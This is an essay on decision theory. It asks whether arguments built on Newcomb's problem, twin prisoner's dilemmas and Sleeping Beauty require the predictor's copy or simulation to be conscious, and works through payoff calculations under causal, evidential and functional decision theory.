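# Do thought experiments about copies and ghosts need the copies to be conscious?

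## The puzzles, the decision theories and the question

Decision theory studies which choice is rational for someone with given beliefs and goals. Several of its best-known thought experiments involve a copy of you, the person choosing. The copy may be a twin who reasons exactly as you do, a model of you that a predictor consults before you act, or a figure who exists only in someone's hypothetical reasoning. Here, a "copy" is anything other than you whose choice matches yours because it works as you do or because someone modelled it on you. A human twin has experiences, a page of notes about your habits does not, and people disagree about whether a simulation (a detailed step-by-step computation of your thinking) does.

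Many arguments use the presence of a copy to reach a conclusion about what you should do. In some, you must choose while unsure whether you are the original or the copy, and it is natural to think that only something with experiences could be in that position. Others require only that the copy's choice match yours, so it may not matter whether the copy feels anything. The question is which of these arguments, if any, work only when the copy is conscious.

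### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the most famous of these puzzles, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. You face two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor with a good record examined you and put the million in the opaque box only if it foresaw that you would take that box alone. Nobody can now change the contents.

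| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You take the opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that you should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value, which is the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Your act cannot change the prediction, so the probability that the million is already in the box, p, is the same whichever act you choose. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever the value of p, because it pays $1,000 more in each column of the table. This is true even if the predictor is infallible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, someone who one-boxes in front of a perfect predictor is certain of the million but would still have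 done better by taking both boxes.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that you should choose the act that, taken as evidence, goes with the highest expected value. Your choice is evidence about the prediction, since the predictor is usually right. Write R for the predictor's accuracy, and suppose it is the same for people who take one box and people who take two. If you one-box, the million is there with probability R, so you can expect R × $1,000,000. If you two-box, the million is there only when the predictor has made a mistake, so you can expect $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. At 90% accuracy the two figures are $900,000 and $101,000, in an example worked by the statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. One-boxing comes out ahead whenever

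R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000,

which simplifies to R > 0.5005. A predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough to set the two theories against each other. Even if the hidden prize were only ten times the visible sum, the threshold would rise no higher than 0.55. Nozick presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everyone would take both boxes, but Neal thinks he was wrong about that, and plenty of later writers have discussed the problem with a predictor who is right nine times in ten.

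The evidential calculation also requires R to hold for you in particular, given everything you know about yourself. Neal shows how this condition can fail with a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. Her classmates in the audience scoff at one-boxing, so she can work out that the oracle expects people like her to two-box and has left the opaque box empty. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about what is in the box, and supporters of EDT and CDT mostly agree that she should take both boxes.

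People who one-box tend to get a million, and people who two-box a thousand. Defenders of CDT reply that the problem is set up to reward irrationality, and that two-boxers do the best they can given what is already in the boxes. They can also grant that it would be wise to become disposed to one-box before the predictor examines you, while maintaining that the act of one-boxing would still be a mistake.

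### The policy view

The policy view is a family of theories that remove this gap between the wise disposition and the wise act. Under these theories, you choose the output of your decision process wherever that process is used. Under CDT, you ask what your act will cause, and under EDT, you ask which act would be the best news. Under the policy view, you ask which rule you would want your decision process to follow, given that other things in the world run the same process or respond to a model of it.

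Functional decision theory is the member of the family that matters most here. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set it out in *Functional Decision Theory*, where they compare you and the predictor's model of you to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both are asked for 6288 + 1048, both will show 7336, though neither causes the other's answer. To imagine that sum coming out differently, you have to imagine it coming out differently on both machines. In the same way, when you imagine your decision process concluding "take both boxes", you should imagine the predictor's model concluding it too. You then have only two scenarios to compare. In one, you one-box and the opaque box is very probably full. In the other, you two-box and it is very probably empty. The first is better, so someone following functional decision theory one-boxes.

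EDT recommends the same choice, so we need another case to distinguish the two theories. In this case, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and nearly always gives them lung cancer, but smoking itself does no harm. On the standard reading of EDT, you should abstain because smoking would be evidence that you have the lesion, though some versions of EDT avoid this result. The agent that Yudkowsky and Soares describe smokes. The lesion contains no model of her reasoning, so she has no reason to think it would be absent if she reached a different conclusion. On their theory, then, a copy matters to your decision only if its behaviour follows from the same decision process as yours, and a correlation with your choice is not enough.

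In updateless decision theory, a close relative, you judge a rule as it would have looked before you learned which situation you are in. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, put a similar idea in terms of what you would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, perhaps imaginary, time. In Newcomb's problem the answer is one-boxing. A follower of CDT may also wish she had committed herself, but only if the commitment would have caused a better prediction. If the predictor worked from her DNA at birth, Cooper and colleagues point out, CDT gives her no reason at any later time to commit to one-boxing. They rank policies by the payoff each one makes probable, however that payoff comes about, so one-boxing still comes out better.

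### Exact twins

In the prisoner's dilemma, two people separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a version played by psychological twins. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, she receives $1,001,000 and the other receives nothing. The twins sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate, but each knows that the other reasons exactly as she does.

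A follower of CDT defects because her choice has no effect on her twin's, and defecting brings her an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so both leave with $1,000. A follower of EDT cooperates, because her cooperating is excellent evidence that her twin does the same. A follower of the policy view also cooperates, but she does so because the same reasoning will produce both choices, and she would rather it led both of them to cooperate.

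The payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction, and the philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two are the same decision problem. The twin is a person, with as good a claim to experience as you have, but the predictor's representation of you could be a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. Yudkowsky and Soares mention all three and allow any of them in their argument. Anyone who thinks the argument works for the twin but not for the notes has to explain what the twin's experience adds.

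### Not knowing which one you are

One possible explanation is that you could be the twin but could not be the notes. This explanation relies on self-locating uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which of several individuals you are, even when you know everything else about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) illustrates it with Lewis's case of two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Even so, neither knows which of the two he is.

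Sleeping Beauty is the standard test case for how confident you should be that you are one candidate and not another. On Sunday, researchers explain the experiment to Beauty and put her to sleep. They wake her on Monday for a short chat, put her back to sleep and erase her memory of the day. Then they toss a fair coin, and wake her on Tuesday for an identical chat only if it lands tails. When Beauty wakes and does not know what day it is, how confident should she be that the coin lands heads?

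"Halfers" answer 1/2. On Sunday she gave heads a probability of 1/2, she knew then that she would wake, and she has learned nothing since that bears on the coin. "Thirders" answer 1/3. She might be in any of three awakenings: Monday with heads, Monday with tails, or Tuesday with tails. The two tails awakenings feel the same, so she should find them equally likely. If someone told her that it was Monday, the coin toss would still be to come, so she should then find heads and tails equally likely. All three awakenings therefore have the same probability, 1/3.

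Halfers disagree about how confident Beauty should be in heads once she learns that it is Monday. Those who follow Lewis give the heads awakening 1/2 and each tails awakening 1/4. Ruling out Tuesday then leaves her 2/3 confident that a fair coin, not yet tossed, will land heads, which most people find hard to believe. "Double halfers" keep her at 1/2 before and after, and give up the ordinary rule for updating on evidence in such cases. Thirders account for most published positions, according to Ackermans (2026), whose *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* adds an argument against Lewis's followers. Suppose that Beauty has a lucid dream each morning, before the researchers might wake her. While she dreams, four combinations of day and coin are possible, and if she treats them evenly, each gets 1/4. Waking rules out Tuesday with heads. The other three remain equally likely, so her confidence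 in heads drops to 1/3. A halfer can object that the original Beauty has no dreams, or none in which she reasons well enough for the rules of probability to apply.

The dream matters because it gives Beauty a point of view at a time when she would otherwise have none. In the original story, when Beauty asks herself what day it is, she can rule out Tuesday after heads because she would be asleep then. A similar issue arises with predictors. Cooper and colleagues consider one that tosses a coin, fills the opaque box at random on heads, and simulates you on tails. A halfer should then be 1/4 confident of being the simulation, and a thirder 1/3. Both figures depend on the assumption that you might be a simulation.

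Two ideas from the philosophy of mind bear on whether a copy is conscious. The first is functionalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as the doctrine that what makes something a thought, a desire or a pain is the role it plays in a cognitive system, whatever its internal constitution. If this is also true of consciousness, anything that works the way a conscious mind works is conscious, whether it is made of neurons or silicon.

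In philosophy, a zombie is a being physically identical to a conscious person but without experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies*, few if any people think that zombies exist, though many hold that they are at least conceivable. Because a computer simulation is not a physical duplicate of a brain, arguments about copies use the word more broadly, for anything that behaves and processes information exactly as a conscious person does but has no experience.

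### Three ways in which a copy can matter

The presence of a copy can give you a reason to choose one way or another. Call this the force of a copy argument. It comes from three different places:

- You might be the copy.
- The copy's choice depends on the same thing as yours.
- Something good or bad happens to the copy.

For short, these are identity, dependence and welfare. Consciousness may matter differently to each.

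Arguments from identity rely on self-locating uncertainty. If you might be the simulation the predictor relies on, your choice might determine whether the million goes into the box, and then even a follower of CDT has a reason to take only the opaque box. The argument fails if you can rule out being the copy. You are having experiences as you deliberate, so if the copy has none, it seems you can rule this out, much as Sleeping Beauty, once awake, can rule out that it is Tuesday after heads. But a copy that processes information exactly as you do would arrive at the words "I am having experiences" by the same steps, and it is not obvious how far you can trust your own confidence if a zombie would express it too. Cooper and colleagues suggest that perhaps whether you should identify with a thing ought to depend only on how it behaves or functions. In that case, a prediction that is sure to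 match your choice might count as a possible you even if it has no experiences.

Dependence does not seem to require consciousness directly, but it may do so indirectly. Calculators' answers agree even though calculators feel nothing. Dependence also works differently from identity. As Cooper and colleagues explain, someone who might be a simulation influences either the physical choice or the prediction, depending on which she is making, whereas someone who settles the output of a shared process influences both at once. But perhaps how things feel to you helps produce your decisions, so that nothing could reliably choose as you do without feeling something. Any copy good enough for the argument would then be conscious, even though the argument never mentions consciousness. A functionalist may suspect that this is true of a detailed simulation but not of a few notes on paper.

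Welfare plays no part in the usual form of Newcomb's problem. Neal lists as a condition that the participants care only about the money they themselves receive. If the predictor tormented its simulation of anyone who two-boxes, a decent person would have a reason to one-box that has nothing to do with the million dollars. Consciousness seems to matter most directly here, because many people think that nothing can go well or badly for a thing that feels nothing. Not everyone agrees, since you might care whether something with your goals achieves them, whether or not it feels anything.

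The twin dilemma can involve all three: uncertainty about who you are, dependence between your choice and your twin's, and a twin who can be helped or hurt by what you do. This makes it easy to attribute the effect of one to another. If your room is painted white and your twin's green, and you are both told who is in which, you are no longer unsure who you are. Her choice will still match yours if the colour of a wall has no bearing on how either of you reasons. If she is replaced by a sheet of notes that always gives your answer, the dependence remains, but nobody is in the other room to be glad of the money. If she is replaced by a stranger who decides by tossing a coin, you can't infer his choice from yours, but he can still be hurt by what you do.

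## The case that you might be a conscious simulation

The best-known argument from identity gives a follower of CDT an ordinary causal reason to take one box. If the predictor works by simulating people, she might be the simulation, and her choice would then come before the boxes are filled.

At least four people seem to have thought of this independently. Neal (2006) briefly set out the argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, about twenty years after he wrote it up in a paper that the journal *Mind* rejected. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2005) posted his own version on his blog in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, and a blogger called Count Iblis followed a month later. Later, a mathematics student who had found none of these worked the idea out again in *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

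Neal finds it strange that philosophers had missed the possibility that you might be the simulation. Lewis wrote in 1979 that the best way to predict whether he would take the thousand would be to build a replica of him, put it in a replica of his situation, and watch what it did. He even suggested making an atom-for-atom copy, but he didn't ask how he could tell that he was not the replica.

### What the argument assumes

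The argument has four premises:

- The predictor makes its prediction by simulating your deliberation in detail.
- The simulation is conscious.
- You cannot tell whether you are the simulation or the real participant.
- You want the real participant to get the money, whichever of the two you are.

Neal and Aaronson both support the premise about simulation by arguing that a very reliable predictor would have to reproduce nearly all of your thinking, since you could base your choice on any memory or passing thought. In 2026 Neal adds that the predictor would have to simulate the room as well as the person, because a broken pencil might change someone's mind. It would also have to finish before the participant started deliberating, either by running the simulation faster than real life or by slowing down time for the participant, for instance in a strong gravitational field. Neal thinks these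 obstacles are almost certainly insurmountable, but assumes they can be overcome to see what would follow.

In his 2006 paper, he uses Newcomb's problem as an example of what can go wrong when a thought experiment includes a fantastic assumption. People accept the assumption but keep using premises that hold only in the ordinary world. Here, they accept a predictor who is almost never wrong, but still assume that the person thinking about the boxes must be the one standing in front of them. The usual argument for two-boxing depends on this second assumption, because taking both boxes gets you the extra $1,000 only if you are the person who will carry them away.

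Neal gets the premise about consciousness from functionalism, which he assumes in both papers and defends in neither.

Aaronson defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour, so a perfect simulation of you is you, just as a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he puts the point less bluntly, asking what right we have to call one entity the real you and another a model if both respond to every situation exactly as you would. He considers himself a one-boxer, and says the only justification for one-boxing that makes sense to him is that he might be the simulation.

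This definition mentions only behaviour, so it seems to make consciousness unnecessary, but Aaronson also needs you to be unsure which of the two you are. He imagines someone trying to prove that she is real by pinching herself, and replies that her simulated double would say and do the same. The double would do so whether or not it felt the pinch. But if it feels nothing, someone who does feel the pinch may think she has proved that she is real, and Aaronson's definition gives her no reason to change her mind unless she already accepts it. A functionalist can tell her that the double feels the pinch too.

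In a footnote, Neal considers the possibility that the simulation is conscious but flawed, so that whoever is inside notices something wrong with the room. You should take one box if you notice such flaws and both if you don't. But then the simulation and the real participant would choose differently, and the predictor would often be wrong. A predictor with a very good record has therefore probably made simulations that can't tell they are simulations.

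Neal suggested in 2006 that the simulated you might want the real you to get the million, either out of sympathy or because you had been planning to give it to charity all along. Aaronson wrote in a comment under *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18* that learning you might be the simulation should change your actions but not your goals. If the simulation did not care about the real participant, the causal argument for one-boxing would fail, because nothing you did as a simulation would matter to you.

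### No influence over the past

Some readers of the LessWrong post objected that it gave up on CDT by letting a choice affect something that had already happened. The student replied that every cause in the scenario comes before its effect. The predictor scans a person, A, and creates a simulation, B. It falsely tells B that it has already made a prediction. B chooses, and the predictor fills A's boxes accordingly before presenting them to A. Only B's choice affects what is in the boxes, but neither A nor B knows which of the two they are, so each has to allow for the possibility of being B.

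A reply under the post compares this to more familiar kinds of ignorance. Suppose you know from family stories that you are descended from someone famous, but not whether you are a grandchild or a great-grandchild. You are unsure of your own place in the world, but nobody thinks this is a problem for CDT.

Nozick supported two-boxing by imagining a friend who can see into both boxes. Whatever the friend saw, he would want you to take both, and you know this even though he isn't allowed to tell you. Neal replies that if you are a simulation, the friend may not be there. If he is there and understands the situation, he will advise you to take one box. This seems right as long as the friend is as unsure as you are about whether he is in the simulation. A friend who knew you were both real would still tell you to take both, but you can't be confident you have such a friend.

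### Neal's calculation

Neal (2026) works through the payoffs. He assumes that you have no information about whether you are the real participant or the simulation, so your credence in each is 1/2. The real participant receives every amount in the table, since the simulation presumably ends soon after it has chosen.

| | You are real, simulation takes one | You are real, simulation takes both | You are the simulation, real participant takes one | You are the simulation, real participant takes both |
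| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, two-boxing pays more in every column. Here it pays more only in the two columns where you are real. A follower of CDT therefore has to weigh the columns by their probabilities. She doesn't need to know how likely the other one is to take one box, because the gain is the same either way. If she is real, one-boxing costs $1,000, and if she is the simulation, it brings in $1,000,000:

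1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,500.

She should take one box, and the result doesn't depend on how accurate the predictor is. Cooper and colleagues had given the same calculation in 2024.

A follower of EDT also treats her choice as evidence about what the other one does. Suppose she takes one box. With probability R, the predictor's accuracy, the other does too, and the real participant gets $1,000,000. With probability 1 − R the other takes both. In that case the real participant gets nothing if she is the real one and $1,001,000 if she is the simulation, for an average of $500,500. The expected values of her two options are:

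One box: R × 1,000,000 + (1 − R) × 500,500

Both boxes: R × 1,000 + (1 − R) × 500,500

The second terms cancel, leaving a difference of $999,000 × R in favour of one-boxing. With a nearly perfect predictor, this is almost $999,000, twice the figure that CDT gives.

CDT and EDT give different figures because there are two of you. The CDT figure is the effect of one choice, with the other's choice held fixed. If both of you switch from two boxes to one, the real participant gains 2 × $499,500, or $999,000. Under EDT, you also count the other's probable switch. Your choice is weaker evidence about the other's when the predictor is less accurate, so the EDT figure falls with R while the CDT figure doesn't change. At an accuracy of one half, your choice is no evidence about the other's, and both figures are $499,500.

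In the ordinary problem, EDT favours one-boxing only when R is above 0.5005. That threshold disappears here because, even if your choice gave no information about the other's, you might be the one whose choice determines whether the box is filled.

Neal uses this agreement to defend CDT. Many people feel that taking both boxes would be foolish when the predictor is almost never wrong, and they count this against CDT. If such a predictor must be running conscious simulations, they are right to take one box, and CDT gives the same answer. For less accurate predictors who rely on statistics about groups of people, Neal thinks that two-boxing, which CDT recommends, is correct and that the intuition for one-boxing is mistaken.

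### If the simulation feels nothing

Neal's case for one-boxing depends on the simulation being conscious, as he acknowledges in a footnote. If you think a detailed simulation is possible but would be a zombie, you would know you are not the simulation, because you know you are not a zombie. Neal thinks you should then treat the prediction like one based on statistics and take both boxes.

The predictor's method, its accuracy and the money could be the same whether or not the simulation is conscious. If it is conscious, Neal would advise you to take one box, and you would almost certainly leave with $1,000,000. If it isn't, he would advise you to take both. The simulation would go through the same steps and also "take" both boxes, so you would almost certainly leave with $1,000. Anyone following his advice would have to settle whether the simulation was conscious before deciding what to do.

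The same thing happens in counterfactual mugging, another puzzle the student discusses. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays you $1,000,000, provided it foresees that you would have handed over the $100 on tails. The student assumes that the predictor makes a prediction only on heads. So when you are asked for the money, either the coin landed tails and you are real, or it landed heads and you are a simulation. With a credence of 1/2 in each, the expected value of paying is 1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $100, or $499,950. If simulations feel nothing and you can therefore rule out being one, you can infer from the request that the coin landed tails, and a follower of CDT would keep her $100.

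Neal says that he will not argue for his view of zombie simulations. Part of it hardly needs an argument if you already accept CDT. Once you are certain that you are real, the only columns of the table that apply are those where two-boxing pays $1,000 more. You might doubt that you can be certain of this, and Neal does not defend the assumption that you know you are not a zombie.

It is also unclear why a zombie simulation should count as a statistical prediction. When Neal defends two-boxing against statistical predictors, he imagines a town whose people descend from Norwegians and Italians. The predictor might use church membership, library records or bowling scores, and many shared influences might link your choice to your neighbours' choices. He argues that if you knew exactly which influences were at work, you would see that taking both boxes was best. A zombie simulation works through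 your own deliberation, thought by thought, rather than relying on your resemblance to your neighbours, and will probably reach whatever conclusion you reach.

Neal seems less sure near the end of the paper. He considers a simulation that is too accurate to be treated as a statistical prediction but not accurate enough to be conscious, and asks whether functional decision theory might do better than CDT in that case. He says that without an adequate understanding of consciousness, it is hard to know whether such cases exist. A detailed zombie simulation, if one is possible, would be a very similar case, because it would predict you far better than a statistical method could but would have no experience. If functional decision theory might be right about the less accurate simulation, it is hard to see why the footnote should rule out the theory for the zombie.

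### How sure you need to be

Neal assumes functionalism, so he has no need to ask what someone should do if she is unsure whether the simulation is conscious. The answer follows from his table with a little more arithmetic. Let s be your credence that you are the simulation. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 if you are and loses $1,000 if you are not, so a follower of CDT should take one box whenever

s × 1,000,000 > (1 − s) × 1,000.

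This simplifies to s > 1/1001, or just under 0.1%. You only need to think that being the simulation is more than a thousandth as likely as being the real participant.

Using a ratio also deals with a worry that Neal sets aside, which is that the whole scenario might be a simulation, with no real participant and no real money, if someone can simulate you this well. In that case, neither choice would gain or lose anyone any money. Allowing for this makes the two remaining possibilities less likely but doesn't change the ratio between them.

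Let p be the probability that the simulation is conscious, and suppose that if it isn't, you can be certain you are not the simulation. Then you could be either of two candidates if the simulation is conscious, but only one if it isn't. The Sleeping Beauty problem has the same structure, so halfers and thirders will give different answers.

A halfer keeps the probability that the simulation is conscious at p when she finds herself deliberating, and divides it equally between the simulation and the real participant, so s = p/2. A thirder weights each candidate by the full probability of the possibility that candidate belongs to. The simulation and the real participant alongside it each have weight p, and the real participant with no conscious counterpart has weight 1 − p. These weights add up to 1 + p, so s = p/(1 + p). When p is 1/2, the two formulas give 1/4 and 1/3, the values Cooper and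 colleagues found for a predictor that tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate you.

The table shows how high p must be before a follower of CDT should take one box, with $1,000,000 at stake in the opaque box and different amounts in the visible one.

| Money in the visible box | Credence needed in being the simulation | Probability of consciousness needed, halfing | Probability of consciousness needed, thirding |
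| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| $100,000 | 9.1% | 18.2% | 10% |
| $500,000 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 50% |

With the usual amounts, a halfer should take one box unless she is more than 99.8% sure that no computer could ever be conscious. Even if she is 99% sure, the remaining 1% is five times the chance she needs to justify taking one box. If the visible box holds $100,000 instead, she should take both boxes unless she thinks there is at least an 18% chance that the simulation is conscious. Many people who disagree about whether machines can be conscious would then also disagree about how many boxes to take, even if they all followed CDT.

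The probability p must also account for doubts about the predictor's method. If you think there is a one in five chance that it uses a detailed simulation, and a one in five chance that such a simulation would be conscious, p is 4%. That is much more than the argument needs when the visible box holds $1,000, but less than it needs when the box holds $100,000.

The thirder's threshold is always the visible sum divided by the hidden one. You would reach the same threshold if you made a plan before the predictor examined you and expected a copy to follow it only if the copy was conscious. Planning to take one box would cost you the visible money for certain and gain you the million with probability p. This fits a result by Piccione and Rubinstein that Cooper and colleagues discuss. When your choice affects other things only through exact copies of you, the plan that looks best in advance is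 also one that a follower of CDT can accept when she has to choose, provided she reasons as a thirder, whereas a halfer may refuse to carry out the plan even though she was right to make it.

But thirding has the awkward consequence that you can become nearly certain that simulations are conscious without learning anything about minds. Suppose you initially think there is a 50% chance that they are conscious, and the predictor runs one simulation. As soon as you start deliberating, thirding raises this probability to 2/3, because there are two conscious deliberators if the simulation is conscious and only one if it isn't. If the predictor runs a thousand simulations, the probability rises to 99.9%.

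Neal discusses a similar case, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the presumptuous philosopher. In this case, a philosopher prefers a theory that the universe contains ten trillion intelligent species to a theory that it contains ten, only because she exists, and hardly any experiment could change her mind. Bostrom takes the example as a reason to reject this reasoning. Neal, who thinks the arguments for 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty are conclusive, replies that the presumptuous philosopher is right if the theories disagree only about how densely observers are spread through a universe of a given size. If they disagree about the size of the universe, he thinks no clear conclusion follows.

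You might also object that whether simulations are conscious is not like a coin toss. If functionalism is true, it is presumably true everywhere and could not have been false. Neal allows for this kind of uncertainty in his puzzles about observers. He says the coin could be replaced by the question of whether the 1,341,735th digit of π is even, as long as nobody involved knows the answer. That digit is fixed too, but you can still reason about it with probabilities. With the usual $1,000 in the visible box, neither objection matters much, because the halfer's and thirder's thresholds are both so low.

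### Three simulations

Neal also considers a predictor whose simulations are not perfectly reliable. It runs three and predicts the choice that most of them make. All three are conscious, so your credence in being a simulation is 3/4. He supposes that all four of you can randomise, for instance by tossing coins, and that each of you takes one box with the same probability, x.

If everyone always takes one box, the real participant gets exactly $1,000,000. She can do slightly better if everyone occasionally takes both. She collects an extra $1,000 when she does so herself, and she loses nothing when a single simulation does, because the other two outvote it. She loses the million only if at least two simulations take both boxes in the same round, which is extremely rare if each seldom does. The best value of x is about 0.99983, which means taking both boxes about once in 6,000 times. The real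 participant then gets $1,000,000.08 on average.

Neal then checks whether the figure also makes sense to someone who is deliberating and doesn't know which of the four she is. With probability 1/4 she is real, and one-boxing costs her $1,000. With probability 3/4 she is a simulation, and her choice matters only if the other two disagree, which happens with probability 2x(1 − x). She is indifferent between the two acts when

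3/4 × 2x(1 − x) × $1,000,000 = 1/4 × $1,000,

and this gives the same value of x. If everyone took one box slightly more often than that, she would prefer to take both, and if everyone did so slightly less often, she would prefer to take one.

Neal thinks this refutes the idea that the real participant and her simulations are one person who must always make the same choice. If they were, randomising separately would make no sense, and the eight cents would be unattainable. He suspects that some arguments for one-boxing rest on this idea. Aaronson's 2005 argument seems to, as he compares you and your double to Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens, two names for the same man. By 2013 Aaronson described two entities, separated in space and time but "tethered together" by common interests, which is closer to Neal's view.

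Treating the four as separate people has a problem that Neal does not mention. Suppose you expect the other three to take both boxes every time. If you are a simulation, the other two simulations will outvote you, so your choice makes no difference. If you are real, one-boxing loses you $1,000. If you follow CDT, you should therefore take both boxes, and so should each of the others if she expects the other three to do so. All four can apply CDT correctly and believe that they are probably simulations, yet the real participant still gets only $1,000. This problem does not arise with a single simulation, because its choice always decides what goes into the box.

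Elsewhere in the paper, where CDT also allows more than one stable choice, Neal follows the philosopher Frank Arntzenius and picks the one with the highest expected payoff. Choosing this way would help the real participant here too. But you would have to compare what happens when all four of you take one box almost every time with what happens when all four always take both. That means comparing rules for everyone to follow, even though you control only one of the four choices.

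## The case that a shared decision process is enough

If Neal is right, you have to settle whether the simulation is conscious before you can decide how many boxes to take. Many one-boxers think you can decide without settling this. They care that the prediction matches your choice, or that it matches for the right kind of reason, and neither seems to require anything in the prediction to be conscious.

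### Correlation alone

A follower of EDT has the simplest reason to ignore whether the copy is conscious. Her calculation in Newcomb's problem uses only the two sums of money and the predictor's accuracy, R. Suppose one predictor is right 99% of the time because it runs zombie simulations, and another is right 99% of the time because it has read everybody's diaries. She expects $990,000 from one-boxing and $11,000 from two-boxing with either predictor.

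If the simulation were conscious, these figures would change a little, because she would have to allow for the possibility that she was the simulation. Neal's formulas give $995,005 and $5,995, so she would still take one box. The simulation's consciousness could change her choice only if the predictor were hardly better than a coin toss. When R is below 0.5005, the ordinary calculation favours two boxes, while Neal's favours one.

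Evidential decision theory (EDT) requires only that the prediction correlate with the agent's choice, so a diary or a gene could serve as well as a shared decision process. Critics therefore raise the smoking lesion case, in which EDT, on the standard reading, recommends that the agent give up smoking even though it would do her no harm. Anyone who finds that recommendation absurd will want a further condition on the prediction, and will have to explain why that condition doesn't include conscious experience.

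### Setting the output

The policy view supplies such a condition. The expected payoff of an act a can be written in much the same way for all three theories:

EDT: E(payoff | act = a)

CDT: E(payoff | do(act = a))

Functional decision theory: E(payoff | do(output = a))

The bar in the first line means "given that". The word "do" marks something you imagine setting by hand, so that its effects follow but everything else stays the same. In the second line you set your own act, which doesn't change the contents of the boxes. In the third you set the output of your decision process, which changes whatever depends on that output, including things that happened before you acted. In Cooper and colleagues' sketch of the idea, the agent chooses an abstract fact, namely what it chooses, and this affects both how many boxes it takes and whether the opaque one contains the million.

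To apply the third line to Newcomb's problem, you need to know whether the predictor's prediction depends on that output. A conscious simulation meets this condition, as does a zombie simulation, or notes on scratch paper if the predictor used them to work through your reasoning about the boxes. A record of how people from your town usually choose doesn't obviously meet it, however accurate the record is. Critics of functional decision theory doubt that there is always a fact about which steps a physical thing is working through, but that is a separate question from whether it feels anything.

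### Twins made of software

The clearest argument for this view replaces the human twins with programs. In this version, you are a deterministic program, meaning that your inputs completely determine what you do, and you want money only for yourself. Someone makes a perfect copy of you and runs the two of you on machines far apart, in identical simulated rooms that each contain a whiteboard. You can send the other program $1,000,000 or keep $1,000.

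As with the human twins, if you both follow CDT, you each get $1,000 when you could each have had $1,000,000. With programs, it is especially clear that the two of you can't do different things. If you draw a horse on your whiteboard, your copy draws the same horse on theirs, and if you try to be unpredictable, your copy makes the same choices you do. Rolling dice won't help, since the dice are simulated too and land the same way in both rooms.

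The usual argument for keeping the money is that you end up $1,000 better off whatever the other program does. This argument compares sending with keeping while holding the other program's choice fixed, so it relies on outcomes in which one of you sends and the other keeps, and the set-up makes those outcomes impossible.

A defender of CDT can object that if the programs are in fact going to keep the money, determinism makes "both send" impossible too, so it is no use saying what would have happened if they had sent it. That is true, but it applies to every choice a deterministic agent makes. A chess program, for example, evaluates moves it will not play. Anyone who deliberates has to imagine acts before knowing which one she will perform, and has to hold some things fixed while she does so. The objection gives no reason to hold fixed what the other program does, as CDT does, rather than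 the fact that the two programs are the same, as the policy view does.

Someone who is sure that no program could ever have experiences can follow this argument without changing her mind, because it uses only determinism, identical code and identical inputs. Imagining how the simulated room looks from the inside may help, but no step requires the program to experience anything.

### How much of you the predictor needs

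The argument needs much less than a perfect copy of you, which would be hard to come by. Supporters of the policy view distinguish you from your decision process, which is only a small part of you. Something would have to share your memories, your mood and the unsteadiness of your hand to draw the same horse as you on a distant whiteboard, but it may need only the few steps of reasoning that settle your choice to take the same number of boxes as you.

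A weaker predictor might not be able to guess what you would draw but could still tell that you will take one box, because it knows which short argument you accept and has worked through it. That part of your thinking took place before the boxes were filled. The predictor didn't reproduce the rest of you, such as your stiff neck or the tune in your head.

On this account, it is a little misleading to say that you control the prediction. In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose between stag, which yields more but only if both hunt it, and hare, which yields less but is safe. If both choose stag after doing the same arithmetic, that arithmetic determined both choices, and neither hunter controlled the other. In the same way, the reasoning that leads you to take one box also led the predictor to fill it.

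If this is right, the predictor needs to share only a small part of your reasoning, and it can leave out most of your experiences. But how much it needs to share depends on who is choosing. A predictor can easily model someone who settled on one-boxing years ago. Someone who is still torn might be swayed by her mood or by the last argument she heard, and predicting her choice might take something close to the detailed simulation that Neal has in mind. It would then be harder to dismiss the idea that the simulation is conscious.

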